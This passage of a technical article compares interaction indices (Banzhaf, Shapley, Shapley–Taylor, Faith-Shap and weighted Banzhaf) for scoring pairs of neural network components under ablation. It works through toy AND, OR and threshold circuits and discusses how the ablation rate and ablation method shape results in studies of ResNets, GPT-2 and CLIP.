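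Naudot and colleagues describe leave-one-out, the single-component version of the external index, as counterfactual, meaning that it measures what would happen if one component were absent and all else remained. This is often exactly what one wants to know about a network in use. The external index also takes only 79 runs to score all 66 pairs among twelve heads (the intact network, twelve single ablations and 66 double ones), whereas the full set of coalitions takes 4,096.

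Scoring a pair with all other components ablated misses every effect that needs a third component. With all others intact, the score includes the full Möbius coefficient of every larger set that contains the pair, so a purely three-way effect appears at full strength in three different pairs. The averaged indices give these coefficients less weight but still include them.

### All of them as averages over p

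These indices look like a miscellany, but a single result organises them. Plot the mixed derivative for i and j, which is the weighted Banzhaf score, against the shared probability p. For A and C in the four-head example it is 7p². This curve contains the other scores:

- at p = 0 its height is 0, the score with everything else ablated;
- at p = 1/2 it is 1.75, the Banzhaf score;
- at p = 1 it is 7, the score with everything else intact;
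- its average over p from 0 to 1 is 7/3, or 2.33, the Shapley score;
- its average with density 2p, which favours high values of p, is 3.5, the chaining score.

For a given p, a context of size t has weight p^t (1−p)^(n−2−t). Averaging this over p from 0 to 1 gives t!(n−2−t)!/(n−1)!, the Shapley weight. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that every index in their family is such an average, with exactly one distribution of p for each set size. So choosing a size-based weighting amounts to choosing a distribution over how heavily to ablate the network.

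The theorem requires weights for networks of every size that stay consistent when a component that does nothing is added. Li and Yu, in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, give an example of weights for single components that fail this test, and the example also works for pairs. Suppose a pair's score in a four-head network averages only the two contexts in which exactly one of the other heads is intact. No non-negative size-based weighting for five heads reproduces these scores when the fifth head is idle. If a researcher always ablates the same intermediate number of heads, the scores can therefore depend on how many idle heads the analysis includes.

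Li and Yu also place Beta Shapley in this scheme. Beta Shapley is a method for valuing individual training examples, in which p follows a Beta distribution, with density proportional to p^(a−1)(1−p)^(b−1). Large a favours nearly intact coalitions, large b nearly ablated ones. For a pair, the total weight of the contexts of size t is

(n−2 choose t) × B(a + t, b + n − 2 − t) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function. Li and Yu treat single players only, and carrying the weights over to pairs involves a choice, because Fujimoto and colleagues' theorem allows a different distribution for each size of set. Reduced-partnership consistency settles it by requiring the same distribution for all sizes.

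With a = b = 1 the distribution is uniform and gives the Shapley index. When a and b grow together it narrows around one half, and the weights approach those of Banzhaf. At a = b = 4 and n = 12, contexts with four to six heads intact receive 46% of the weight and the fully intact context 1.5%, between the Shapley and Banzhaf figures. For pairs, a = 2 and b = 1 reproduce the chaining index. (Papers and programs may list the two parameters in either order, so it is worth checking which end of the scale a given setting favours.)

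### A shared probability or separate ones

Averaging uniformly over p gives the Shapley index if all components share one unknown p, and the Banzhaf index if each component has its own. A shared p makes the components' states correlated, because finding one intact suggests that p is high, which makes the others more likely to be intact. Two given components are both intact with probability 1/3 if they share p, compared with 1/4 if their probabilities are separate. In the twelve-head network, all ten other heads are intact with probability 1/11 if they share p, compared with 1/1,024 if their probabilities are separate.

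Marichal and Mathonet also show that only the mean of each distribution matters when the probabilities are separate. When the probability is shared, its spread matters too, which is why the Shapley index differs from the Banzhaf index even though p averages one half in both.

So ignorance about which coalitions will occur does not determine a single weighting, and a researcher who chooses what to ablate is not ignorant in either sense. Naudot and colleagues write that a weighting reflects an assumption about which coalitions are more likely or more relevant. Because the researcher chooses the coalitions, only relevance can justify a weighting here.

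### Adding up to the total

Shapley scores for single components add up to the total effect, which is the most common argument for using Shapley scores. Whether Shapley interaction scores also add up to the total depends on the version.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, point out that under the Shapley and chaining interaction indices only the single-component scores add up to the total. Since these already account for all of it, including the pair scores would preserve the total only if the pair scores summed to zero, which in general they don't. Three other versions are additive when one includes every set up to a chosen maximum size, here two:

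- n-Shapley values, which *SVARM-IQ* (2024), a paper on estimating interaction scores, credits to Bordt and von Luxburg, keep the Shapley interaction scores for the largest sets and adjust the smaller ones to compensate;
- the Shapley–Taylor index gives each component its effect with everything else ablated, and divides the Möbius coefficient of every larger set equally among its pairs;
- Faith-Shap, Tsai and colleagues' own proposal, takes the coefficients of a weighted quadratic fit that is exact for the intact and the fully ablated network.

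In the four-head example the total effect is 9, and the scores come out as follows.

| Version | Sum of the 4 single scores | Sum of the 6 pair scores | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Chaining | 9 | 19 | 28 |
| n-Shapley values | −3 | 12 | 9 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Faith-Shap | −1.6 | 10.6 | 9 |
| Banzhaf | 5.5 | 8.5 | 14 |

Three of the versions account exactly for the total of 9, yet they attribute 12, 5 and 10.6 to pairs. Additivity, the requirement that scores sum to the total, therefore doesn't establish how much of an effect is due to interaction. Tsai and colleagues note that linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and additivity no longer determine a unique index once pairs are included. Scores for single heads can also be hard to interpret. Faith-Shap gives head C a score of −1.4, although restoring C never lowers the output.

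These three versions also average second differences for pairs by context size, so they fit the scheme above. The n-Shapley values use the Shapley weights. For pairs, the Shapley–Taylor weights correspond to a Beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 2, the mirror image of the chaining index's weights, and the Faith-Shap weights correspond to one with a = b = 2.

Tsai and colleagues also object to the recursive axiom, which ties the scores of larger sets to those of smaller ones. They consider it less natural than Shapley's original conditions and see it as a device for securing uniqueness. Fujimoto and colleagues had already called it technical and tailor-made, but they proved that, given linearity, symmetry and their condition on independent partnerships, it is equivalent to reduced-partnership consistency, which requires a partnership to score the same as the merged unit. Anyone who accepts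 that requirement along with the other conditions must therefore accept the recursive axiom. The best quadratic fit also leads to the Banzhaf index, without using the axiom.

### Merging, and equal treatment of runs

Banzhaf scores need not add up to the total, but they are additive under merging, which means a component's scores with C and with D add up to its score with C and D as one unit. Giving more weight to coalitions closer to the intact network breaks this property. In the four-head example with everything else intact, A scores 7 with C, 7 with D and 7 with the merged unit, so adding the two pair scores counts the same four-way effect twice. At p = 0.9, the pair scores add up to 11.34, while A's score with the merged unit is 6.3. The sum equals the merged score for every value function only at p = 1/2.

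This matters more when the choice of components is arbitrary. A researcher can ablate a head at every position in the text at once or at each position separately, and may want the finer scores to add up to the coarser ones. If the components are fixed and nobody intends to regroup them, the property has little use, and choosing a p closer to ordinary use gives up less.

The Banzhaf index also has the advantage of giving each run the same absolute weight in every pair's score. Under the Shapley index with twelve heads, the run of the intact network has a weight of 1/11 in all 66 pair scores, which is 252 times the weight of a context with five of the other ten heads intact. An error in that one measurement would shift all 66 scores in the same direction. But weighting runs equally gives coalition sizes very unequal total weights, and a Banzhaf score depends mostly on runs with about half the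 heads missing. If the network no longer does anything resembling the task in that state, a precise score is of little use.

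## How the weighting changes which pairs look synergistic

Heads A and B of the four-head network score −0.25 under the Banzhaf index and +0.33 under the Shapley index. Both scores come from the same sixteen runs, without noise or sampling error, so the weighting alone changes the sign. How much the weighting matters depends on the logic of the circuit, the set of components that together carry out a task. In small circuits with simple rules, one can derive every score by hand and see which joint effects each weighting emphasizes.

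### One pair with two signs

A and B have a second difference of −2 in three of their four contexts and of +5 in the fourth, where C and D are both intact. Let w be the weight of that fourth context. The score is then

5w − 2(1 − w) = 7w − 2

and the pair looks synergistic whenever w exceeds 2/7, or about 0.286. The Banzhaf index counts the four contexts equally, so w is 1/4. The Shapley index gives a third of the weight to each context size, and the intact context is the only one of its size, so w is 1/3. If each other head is intact with probability p, then w is p² and the score is 7p² − 2, which changes sign at p ≈ 0.53.

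| Weighting | w | Score of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Single context, others ablated | 0 | −2 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1/6 | −0.83 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | −0.25 |
| Faith-Shap | 3/10 | +0.10 |
| Shapley | 1/3 | +0.33 |
| Chaining | 1/2 | +1.50 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.9 | 0.81 | +3.67 |
| Single context, others intact | 1 | +5 |

All of these scores are correct. In the intact network, ablating either A or B reduces the output from 9 to 2, so the output depends on both. Once C or D is gone, A and B do the same job and either is enough. The +5 is the relevant score for how the network depends on the two heads in ordinary use, and the −2 is the relevant score for whether B can take over from A in a damaged network. The average of −0.25 is not very useful for either question.

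Banzhaf and Shapley also disagree only narrowly here. If the four-way coefficient were c instead of 7, the Banzhaf score would be −2 + c/4 and the Shapley score −2 + c/3, so their signs would differ only for c between 6 and 8. Larger circuits leave more room for disagreement, because Banzhaf discounts high-order joint effects much more steeply than Shapley does.

### Circuits that need every component, or any one of them

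Suppose a circuit computes the AND, or conjunction, of k particular components, so its output is 1 when all k are intact and 0 otherwise. Any two of these components have a second difference of 1 in contexts where the other k − 2 are intact, and 0 in all other contexts. The pair's score is therefore the total weight of the contexts that contain all k − 2 others. This total is the index's Möbius factor, which is 1/2^(k−2) under Banzhaf, 1/(k−1) under Shapley and p^(k−2) under the weighted index.

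Components outside the circuit don't affect a pair's score, so a pair in a six-way AND gets the same score whether the network has 12 heads or 144.

In an OR circuit, any one of the k components brings the output to 1. Two of them have a second difference of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when the other k − 2 are all ablated, and 0 in every other context, because another component already produces the output. The score is minus the weight of the contexts in which the others are all ablated, which is −1/2^(k−2) under Banzhaf, −1/(k−1) under Shapley and −(1−p)^(k−2) under the weighted index.

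| Components in the circuit | Banzhaf (AND; OR has a minus sign) | Shapley (AND; OR has a minus sign) | AND at p = 0.9 | OR at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.81 | −0.01 |
| 6 | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.656 | −0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.0039 | 0.111 | 0.430 | −0.00000001 |

The Banzhaf score halves with every component added to the circuit, while the Shapley score falls more slowly, from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, because it gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1. For a k-way AND, the Shapley score is the average of p^(k−2) over all p from 0 to 1. In a six-way AND, about 41% of that average comes from values of p above 0.9, and in a six-way OR the same share comes from values below 0.1. Large conjunctions therefore get their Shapley scores mainly from nearly intact networks, and large redundancies get theirs mainly from nearly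 ablated ones. The Banzhaf index gives both very small scores because it puts most of its weight on networks with about half their components ablated.

Banzhaf and Shapley give AND and OR circuits scores of equal size and opposite sign, because their weights stay the same when "intact" and "ablated" are swapped. That swap turns an AND into an OR and reverses the sign of the score. A weighting that favours large or small coalitions lacks this symmetry. If each other component is intact with probability p = 0.9, a pair in a four-way AND scores 0.81 and a pair in a four-way OR scores −0.01. At p = 0.1 the scores are 0.01 and −0.81. Raising p therefore emphasises conjunctions over redundancies.

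A simpler form of this asymmetry appears in activation patching, which copies a component's activity from one model run into another. "Noising" inserts activity from a corrupted prompt into a run on the normal prompt, which amounts to ablating a component while everything else is intact. "Denoising" inserts normal activity into a run on the corrupted prompt, which restores a component while everything else is ablated. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a component C that needs both A and B. Noising either A or B disrupts the output, but denoising either has no effect because the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, denoising detects both and noising detects neither. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) states the general result that noising recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, denoising does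 the reverse, and both recover gates whose inputs add up.

Pair scores follow the same pattern as these results for single components. With everything else intact, a pair in an AND of three or more components scores 1, and a pair in an OR of three or more scores 0 because a third component still produces the output after both members of the pair are removed. Ablating pairs of heads from the intact model therefore does not reveal threefold redundancy.

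Because of this decline, a score also depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. Suppose the output needs A, B and C, and the researcher then splits C into four essential parts, one for each of four positions in the text, so that the circuit has six components. The score of A and B falls from 0.5 to 0.0625 under Banzhaf and from 0.5 to 0.2 under Shapley, although the network hasn't changed. The score measured with all other components intact stays at 1. Banzhaf or Shapley scores from a study of whole heads are therefore not comparable with those from a study of heads at separate positions, even if both studies use the same index.

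### Are the Shapley scores inflated?

The Shapley scores of all the pairs in a circuit can add up to more than the circuit's whole effect. A ten-way AND has a whole effect of 1, but the Shapley scores of its 45 pairs add up to 5, while their Banzhaf scores add up to 0.18. The Shapley total grows in proportion to the size of the circuit. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object to this inflation and propose the Shapley–Taylor index as a remedy.

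One of their examples has three input features that each add 1 to the output, and a further c when all three are present. They would expect each pair to receive a third of the joint effect, c/3, but the Shapley index gives each pair c/2, or 3c/2 in total. They then calculate each feature's separate effect by subtracting half of its pair scores from its Shapley value. They report the result as 1 − c/3, which is negative for c above 3 even though every feature adds 1 by itself. The correct result is (1 + c/3) − c/2 = 1 − c/6, which is negative only for c above 6.

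The objection matters only if you want to divide a total among pairs. An average second difference of c/2 correctly describes two features whose joint effect is c when the third is present and 0 when it is absent. Adding up the three pairs counts that effect more than once. The Banzhaf index also gives c/2 in this example. Its total for the ten-way AND is small because each feature beyond the pair halves the pair's score, and the index isn't designed to divide the effect among pairs.

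The Shapley–Taylor remedy also has a drawback. It gives each pair in a k-way AND a score of 2/(k(k−1)), so that the scores add up to 1, but each pair in a k-way OR a score of −2/k. With ten components, these scores are 0.022 and −0.2. Because the index puts more weight on nearly ablated networks, redundancy among ten heads looks nine times as strong as dependence among them.

### Reversing the order of two pairs

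Most researchers inspect the pairs at the top of a ranked list. In the four-head network, the weighting changes the sign of A and B's score, but A and C always rank higher because their score, 7w, is 2 more than A and B's under every weighting. In other cases, the weighting can also change the order.

In an example with eight heads, the output gains 1 when A to F are all intact and 0.1 when G and H are both intact. The second difference of G and H is 0.1 in every context, so they score 0.1 under every weighting. A pair from the six-way AND scores 0.0625 under Banzhaf and 0.2 under Shapley. The Banzhaf index therefore ranks G and H above all fifteen pairs in the AND, while the Shapley index ranks them below all fifteen. Someone who inspects only the ten highest-scoring pairs would miss G and H under Shapley. Under the weighted index, a pair from the AND scores p⁴, so the Banzhaf ranking reverses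 once p rises from one half to above about 0.56.

The Banzhaf ranking is hard to defend as a description of the network in ordinary use, where losing any one of A to F has ten times the effect of losing G or H. It describes a network with about half its heads ablated instead. All six heads of the AND are intact in only one coalition out of 64, so the larger effect is almost always absent, while G and H are both intact in a quarter of coalitions.

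A pair in an r-way AND of strength C has a Banzhaf score of C/2^(r−2) and a Shapley score of C/(r−1). An isolated pair whose strength lies between these two scores ranks above the AND pair under Banzhaf and below it under Shapley. For C = 1, the two scores are 0.25 and 0.33 when r is 4, 0.0625 and 0.2 when r is 6, and 0.004 and 0.11 when r is 10. The indices can also disagree about a pair's sign, and the range of coefficients where they do widens as r grows. If two heads have a Möbius coefficient of −2 as a pair and also belong to a four-way conjunction, the indices give opposite signs when the four-way coefficient is between 6 and 8. For a six-way conjunction, the range is 10 to 32.

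The weighting also changes how redundant pairs rank. Any two of six interchangeable heads score −0.0625 under Banzhaf and −0.2 under Shapley, while an isolated redundant pair scores −0.1 under both. The isolated pair therefore looks more redundant than the interchangeable heads under Banzhaf and less redundant under Shapley. Raising p doesn't help, because at p = 0.9 each pair among the six heads scores −0.0001 and practically disappears from the list.

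### Circuits that need at least q of n components

Many circuits may need more than one component but not all of them. For example, the output might be 1 when at least q of n components are intact and 0 otherwise. If q − 2 of the others are intact, the output needs both i and j, and the second difference is +1. If q − 1 of the others are intact, either i or j is enough, and the second difference is −1. In all other contexts, i and j make no difference. The score is therefore the total weight of the contexts with q − 2 others intact minus the total weight of those with q − 1.

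For n = 5, each pair has three other components, and there are 1, 3, 3 and 1 contexts with zero, one, two and three of them intact. The Banzhaf index weights all 8 contexts equally, so these sizes get total weights of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, while the Shapley index gives each size a total weight of 1/4.

| Components needed | Banzhaf | Shapley | p = 0.9 | Others intact | Others ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
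| 1 of 5 | −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.001 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 of 5 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.026 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 of 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.216 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 of 5 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.486 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 of 5 | +0.125 | +0.25 | +0.729 | +1 | 0 |

The circuit that needs four of its five components has one spare. In the intact network, ablating any one component has no effect, but ablating any two breaks the circuit. This is redundancy, and a pair's score with everything else intact is −1. The Banzhaf index gives the same pair +0.25, because in a half-ablated network the spare is usually already gone and the circuit needs every component that remains. That is higher than the index gives a pair from the circuit with no spare.

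The sign under the weighted index follows a simple rule. Contexts with q − 1 others intact outweigh those with q − 2 by a factor of (n − q)/(q − 1) × p/(1 − p). The pair is synergistic when this factor is below 1, which works out as

p < (q − 1)/(n − 1)

In the four-of-five circuit, the pair's score changes from positive to negative at p = 0.75. It is +0.10 at p = 0.7 and −0.13 at p = 0.8. A researcher testing a circuit with a spare component has to ablate only a few components at a time, or the spare will look essential.

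The rule gives a border of p = 1/2 for the three-person majority game (n = 3, q = 2), which agrees with the score of 1 − 2p that Marichal and Mathonet calculate.

### Zeros that hide opposite effects

In the three-of-five circuit, a pair scores zero under Banzhaf and Shapley weighting, and also when the other three components are all intact or all ablated. Yet its second difference is +1 in three of the eight contexts and −1 in three others. Ablating a single component from the intact network changes nothing, and neither does restoring one to the fully ablated network. Each component has a Banzhaf value of 0.375, though, so a researcher can tell that the components matter, but not how they work together.

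Dhamdhere and colleagues were surprised that the Shapley index also gives every pair a score of zero in majority games. They were also puzzled by the score of −2 for the three players together in the three-person game. The joint effect of two players is +1 without the third and −1 with the third, so adding the third changes it by −2, which the pair's score of zero doesn't show.

The Shapley–Taylor index avoids the zero, but it scores each pair in the five-component circuits 0.1 for every q from 2 to 5. Its pair scores therefore don't distinguish a circuit that can lose three components from one that can lose none.

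A better check is to see how a pair's score changes with p. For three of five, the weighted score is 3p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is +0.29 at p = 0.2 and −0.29 at p = 0.8. The slope of the curve at p = 1/2 also shows this change, and it equals the sum of the exact scores of the triples that contain the pair. Each of the three triples has a Banzhaf score of −0.5, so the slope is −1.5, which is steep for a pair whose score at that point is zero. Another option is to average the absolute values of the second differences, which gives 0.75 for this pair. In noisy data that average is positive even when no interaction exists, so it needs to be compared with the average for a pair known not to interact.

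Fujimoto and colleagues warn that a score of zero does not necessarily mean that players don't interact. They add that a set of three or more players can score zero because its members do not all interact at once, even though some of them interact in smaller groups.

### When a single odd context decides the sign

The zeros that the Shapley index gives to threshold circuits belong to a wider pattern. Suppose the output depends only on how many components are intact, and write f(s) for the output with s intact. With t others intact, the second difference of any pair is what the component number t + 2 adds minus what the component before it adds. The Shapley index gives every t the same weight, so nearly all the terms cancel, which leaves

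Shapley score = [(f(n) − f(n−1)) − (f(1) − f(0))] / (n − 1)

The score depends only on what the first component adds and what the last one adds, so it is unaffected by where in between a threshold circuit starts to work.

Tsai and colleagues give two examples with eleven players in which the weighting changes a pair's score. In the first, a task needs at least two people, each person contributes 1, and every pair reduces the output by 0.1 because the two may fail to cooperate. The output for zero to eleven people is 0, 0, 1.9, 2.7, 3.4 and so on, reaching 5.5 for both ten and eleven people. Neither the first person nor the last adds anything, so the Shapley score is exactly zero. The Banzhaf score is −0.11, close to the 0.1 lost per pair, and the Shapley–Taylor score is +0.1. In the second example, each pair reduces the output by 0.2, and the scores are −0.21 under Banzhaf, −0.1 under Shapley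 and 0 under Shapley–Taylor.

A pair of people has 512 contexts, and the second difference is negative in 511 of them. It is +1.9 in the context with nobody else present, where the two can start the task together but neither can start it alone. The Shapley index gives this context a weight of 1/10, which is enough to cancel the other 511, while the Banzhaf index gives it a weight of 1/512.

The second example reverses the sign outright. A family earns 3 units per wind turbine, the first turbine is free because the family already owns it, and a discount makes each further turbine cheaper than the one before. The second difference is positive in 511 of the 512 contexts, since the falling cost makes each new member more valuable. With nobody else taking part it is −4.2, because two members together have to pay for what one would have had free. The Banzhaf score is +0.09 and the Shapley score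 −0.12. (The paper's formula for the output adds a logarithm that it should subtract; the published scores match the corrected formula.)

Tsai and colleagues argue that the Banzhaf signs are the intuitive ones in both examples, and that seems right for these two games. But the examples do not show that equal weighting is generally safer, because their unusual behaviour is confined to the smallest coalitions, where the Banzhaf index puts almost none of its weight. If a network behaved oddly whenever about half its components were missing, the Banzhaf index would reflect almost nothing else, while a weighting concentrated near the intact network would leave that behaviour out.

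### When Banzhaf and Shapley agree

Since Banzhaf and Shapley weights coincide for three components, an example as small as the majority game cannot show how the two differ, and neither can some larger ones. Averaging the formula that converts Banzhaf scores to another p over all p from 0 to 1 gives a pair's Shapley score:

A pair's Shapley score equals its Banzhaf score, plus 1/12 of the sum of the Banzhaf scores of all sets of four that contain the pair, plus 1/80 of the same sum for sets of six, and so on for larger even-sized sets.

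The fractions 1/12 and 1/80 are the averages of (p − 1/2)² and (p − 1/2)⁴. Odd-sized sets contribute nothing because the odd powers average to zero. For A and B in the four-head network, the formula gives −0.25 + 7/12 = 0.33. In the six-way AND, a pair scores 0.0625, each of the six sets of four that contain it scores 0.25, and the set of all six scores 1. The pair's Shapley score is therefore 0.0625 + 1.5/12 + 1/80 = 0.2.

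The Banzhaf and Shapley interaction indices therefore agree in a network of any size, as long as no more than three components interact at once. With a Möbius coefficient of 1, they differ by 0.083 for a four-way interaction. The difference peaks at 0.138 for a six-way interaction, then declines slowly. A toy model used to compare the weightings should therefore include at least a four-way interaction.

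Researchers can compare weightings on a real network without any further runs. Thies and colleagues fit a surrogate model, a simple model that predicts the output from which components are intact, and can extract up to ten different indices from the same fit. Differences between those indices can come from the weighting or from errors in the fit, and the fit is likely to be worst for coalition sizes that the researcher rarely sampled.

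## Choosing how many components to ablate at once in a real network

When an experiment ablates random sets of components, the ablation rate determines the coalition weighting. If each component stays intact with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of sampling each context equals its weight in the weighted Banzhaf index. A 10% ablation rate therefore gives the index with p = 0.9, and a 50% rate gives the ordinary Banzhaf index.

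When each component is ablated with probability p = 1/2, the fraction ablated varies less from run to run as the network grows. A language model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads. A run ablates 512 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 16, so about 99.7% of runs ablate between 464 and 560. A run that leaves 90% of the heads intact is more than 25 standard deviations from the average, so in practice no experiment will sample one.

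| p | Heads ablated per run, out of 1,024 | Runs in which ten particular heads all survive | Runs in which both heads of a given pair are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 512 ± 16 | 0.1% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 102 ± 10 | 35% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 51 ± 7 | 60% | 0.25% |
| 0.99 | 10 ± 3 | 90% | 0.01% |

Setting p = 0.9 ablates about one head outside the pair in a network with twelve heads and about a hundred in a network with 1,024, so a value of p that suits a small network may not suit a large one.

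Some researchers ablate the same number of components in every run instead of tossing a coin for each, which is a mistake when estimating pair scores. If m heads are intact in every run, the number of intact pairs is always m(m − 1)/2. Adding a constant c to every pair's coefficient and subtracting c(m − 1)/2 from every single head's coefficient then leaves all the predictions of a quadratic fit unchanged, so we cannot tell from the data whether the pairs are synergistic or redundant on the whole. Fixing this requires runs with at least three different numbers of intact heads, which independent coin tosses produce automatically.

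### The case against one half, and the case for it

The main objection to ablating each component with probability p = 1/2 is that the network may no longer work. A behaviour that needs ten particular heads survives in about one run in a thousand. In nearly all the other runs, performance is at its floor (guessing, for a yes-or-no question), and switching two heads on or off changes nothing. The score is then an average of many zeros and a few runs in which enough heads survived, so it describes a heavily ablated network rather than the one people use.

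A broken network's performance doesn't necessarily stay at a fixed minimum. GPT-2 small, for example, does worse without its name-finding circuit than without any heads at all. Second differences in such a state can be large but have little to do with how the network does its task.

Heavy ablation, however, reveals backup heads. Two of three interchangeable heads interact only when the third is ablated, which happens in half of the contexts at p = 1/2 and in one out of a hundred at p = 0.99. Someone who wants to remove a harmful behaviour from a network needs the heavily ablated contexts to find out whether another head will take over.

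The value p = 1/2 is neutral only relative to a particular list of components, which weakens another argument for it, that any other value is a choice that needs a reason. Ablating half of a network's heads does a different kind of damage from ablating half of its individual neurons, and the axioms don't determine which list to use. The merging property and the equal weight on every run are better reasons for p = 1/2, but they don't make the results informative if ablating half the components breaks the network.

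One option is to use p = 1/2 only within a small group. If a researcher suspects that 20 heads form a circuit, they can keep each of those 20 with probability 1/2 and leave the other 1,004 intact. Each run then ablates about ten heads, though the number can range from none to all 20. This is also a weighted Banzhaf index, in the general form that gives each component its own probability of being kept, which is 1 for every head outside the group. The drawback is that a backup outside the group always stays intact, so two heads in the group that do the same job as it will appear not to interact.

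### What the ablated components are replaced with

The damage at a given p also depends on the ablation method. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, point out that ablating a component doesn't remove it. Setting its weights or activations to zero gives later layers inputs unlike those they normally receive, and a score measures the network's response to that shift.

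Zero ablation also removes components' average outputs, which later layers may rely on, and these losses add up as more components are ablated. Mean ablation keeps the averages and removes only the deviations from them, which should partly cancel across many components. A network should therefore keep working at a lower p under mean ablation than under zero ablation, but this is a prediction to check on the network in question.

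Resampled ablation instead replaces components' outputs with their outputs from another prompt. If all the replacements come from the same prompt, the fully ablated network is close to an ordinary run on that prompt, apart from any parts the researcher didn't count as components. The strangest states are then the mixtures of intact and ablated components, and p = 1/2 puts most of its weight on these mixtures.

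Shah and colleagues also tried halving the chosen components' activations instead of zeroing them in a ResNet-18, a small image classifier. The outputs before and after ablation stayed highly correlated even when they halved 30% of the components. This may be partly arithmetic. If the output responded to each component's scale as the multilinear extension responds to its probability, halving 30% of the components would have the same average effect as zeroing 15%, and a pair's score at p = 1/2 under halving would be a quarter of its score at p = 0.75 under zeroing. Real networks follow this rule roughly at best, but it suggests that gentler ablation, such as halving, acts like a higher p.

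### Ablation rates in component attribution

Shah and colleagues scored single components, not pairs, but documented their choice of ablation rate unusually well. For each example they ablated random sets of components, recorded the margin (the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit of any wrong answer), and fitted a linear model with one coefficient per component. They then measured how well its predictions correlated with the margins after new random ablations.

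| Model and task | Components | Share ablated | Average correlation at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images | 2,306 filters | 10% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 22,720 filters | 5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, children's stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors | 2.5% | 0.66 |

These shares correspond to values of p between 0.9 and 0.975. For the image models, Shah and colleagues measured how much ablation reduced accuracy and how well the margins on individual examples before ablation correlated with those after it. Zeroing 15% of the components considerably reduced the accuracy of the two ResNets, but not that of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They concluded that the right share depends on the architecture and the task.

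Their scores were most accurate near the ablation rate used to fit them. For the ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.74 at 10% to 0.68 at 15%. For the ResNet-50, scores fitted at 5% predicted the effects of light ablations better than scores fitted at 10%, which were better for heavy ablations.

On the ResNet-50, leave-one-out scores, which come from ablating one component at a time in the intact network, had a correlation of only 0.34 with the results of ablating 5% of the filters, or 1,136 at once. The fitted scores reached 0.65, which still leaves more than half of the variance unexplained. Some of that must come from joint effects that a linear model can't represent, and some from estimating 22,720 coefficients with 100,000 runs.

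### Trying several values of p on image–text encoders

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) compared values of p directly in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*. They studied CLIP, a model that turns an image and a caption into vectors and measures how similar they are, to find which words and parts of the image raise that similarity together. Their players are pieces of the input, called tokens, rather than components of the network. The same difficulty still arises, because an image with most patches masked becomes unrecognisable and a caption with most words masked becomes ambiguous.

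One study fitted a quadratic function for each image and caption, predicting the similarity between randomly masked versions of the two when each token is kept with probability p. The coefficients on pairs of tokens are the weighted Banzhaf interactions. The study mainly used p = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

Masking by independent coin tosses also saved them time, because CLIP encodes the image and the caption separately. They could mask each on its own and compute the similarity of every masked image with every masked caption. This gave about two million similarity values in roughly the time that a version with Shapley weights needed for 131,000. They note that nobody knows whether Shapley weights can be split between image and caption in this way.

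On 1,000 image–caption pairs, when tokens were deleted in the order that the scores recommended, p = 0.7 did better while less than half of the input was gone, and p = 0.3 did better after that. Each fit predicted best on masks drawn with its own p. The fit at 0.7 predicted much better on masks drawn at 0.3 than the fit at 0.3 did on masks drawn at 0.7, which Baniecki and colleagues regard as a reason to raise p where heavily masked inputs are undesirable.

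Another test used a composite of four photographs and a caption naming one to four of the objects in them. It measured what share of the total strength of the word–patch interactions had the right sign, meaning positive between a word and the object it names and negative between a word and the other objects. The two versions of CLIP divide the image into 49 and 196 patches.

| Weighting | 49 patches, 1 object | 49 patches, 4 objects | 196 patches, 1 object | 196 patches, 4 objects |
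|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Shapley | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Of the three Banzhaf settings, p = 0.7 does best with 49 patches and p = 0.5 does best with 196. These results give no reason to prefer one p in general. The gaps are at most 0.06, the scores vary between inputs by about as much or more, and the 500 inputs in each column come from only ten combinations of objects. The test also measures agreement with what a person expects, so a score that correctly showed that a model was confused would do badly on it.

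Even the highest of these values, p = 0.7, leaves the input far from intact. With 70 tokens, it keeps 49, give or take 4, and fewer than one mask in a thousand keeps at least 90% of the tokens. So the experiment doesn't show how p = 0.95 would have done. It does show that some partly masked inputs had a lower similarity than the fully masked one.

Thies and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on 200 image–caption pairs with about 60 to 72 tokens each, but only at p = 1/2. They compared estimation methods, giving each between 1,000 and 100,000 model runs. A surrogate model made of decision trees produced better insertion and deletion results than the linear regression that Baniecki and colleagues had used, and than ProxySPEX, which took about ten times as long. Adding a correction for the surrogate's errors also took about ten times as long and did not improve the results.

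All of these gains came from better fits, since the weighting was the same throughout. Comparisons of values of p should therefore keep the estimator and the number of runs fixed, or the effect of a better fit may be mistaken for the effect of a better weighting. The comparison between Banzhaf and Shapley weights in Baniecki and colleagues' study doesn't meet this condition, because the Shapley version had a sixteenth of the similarity values.

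### A procedure for choosing p

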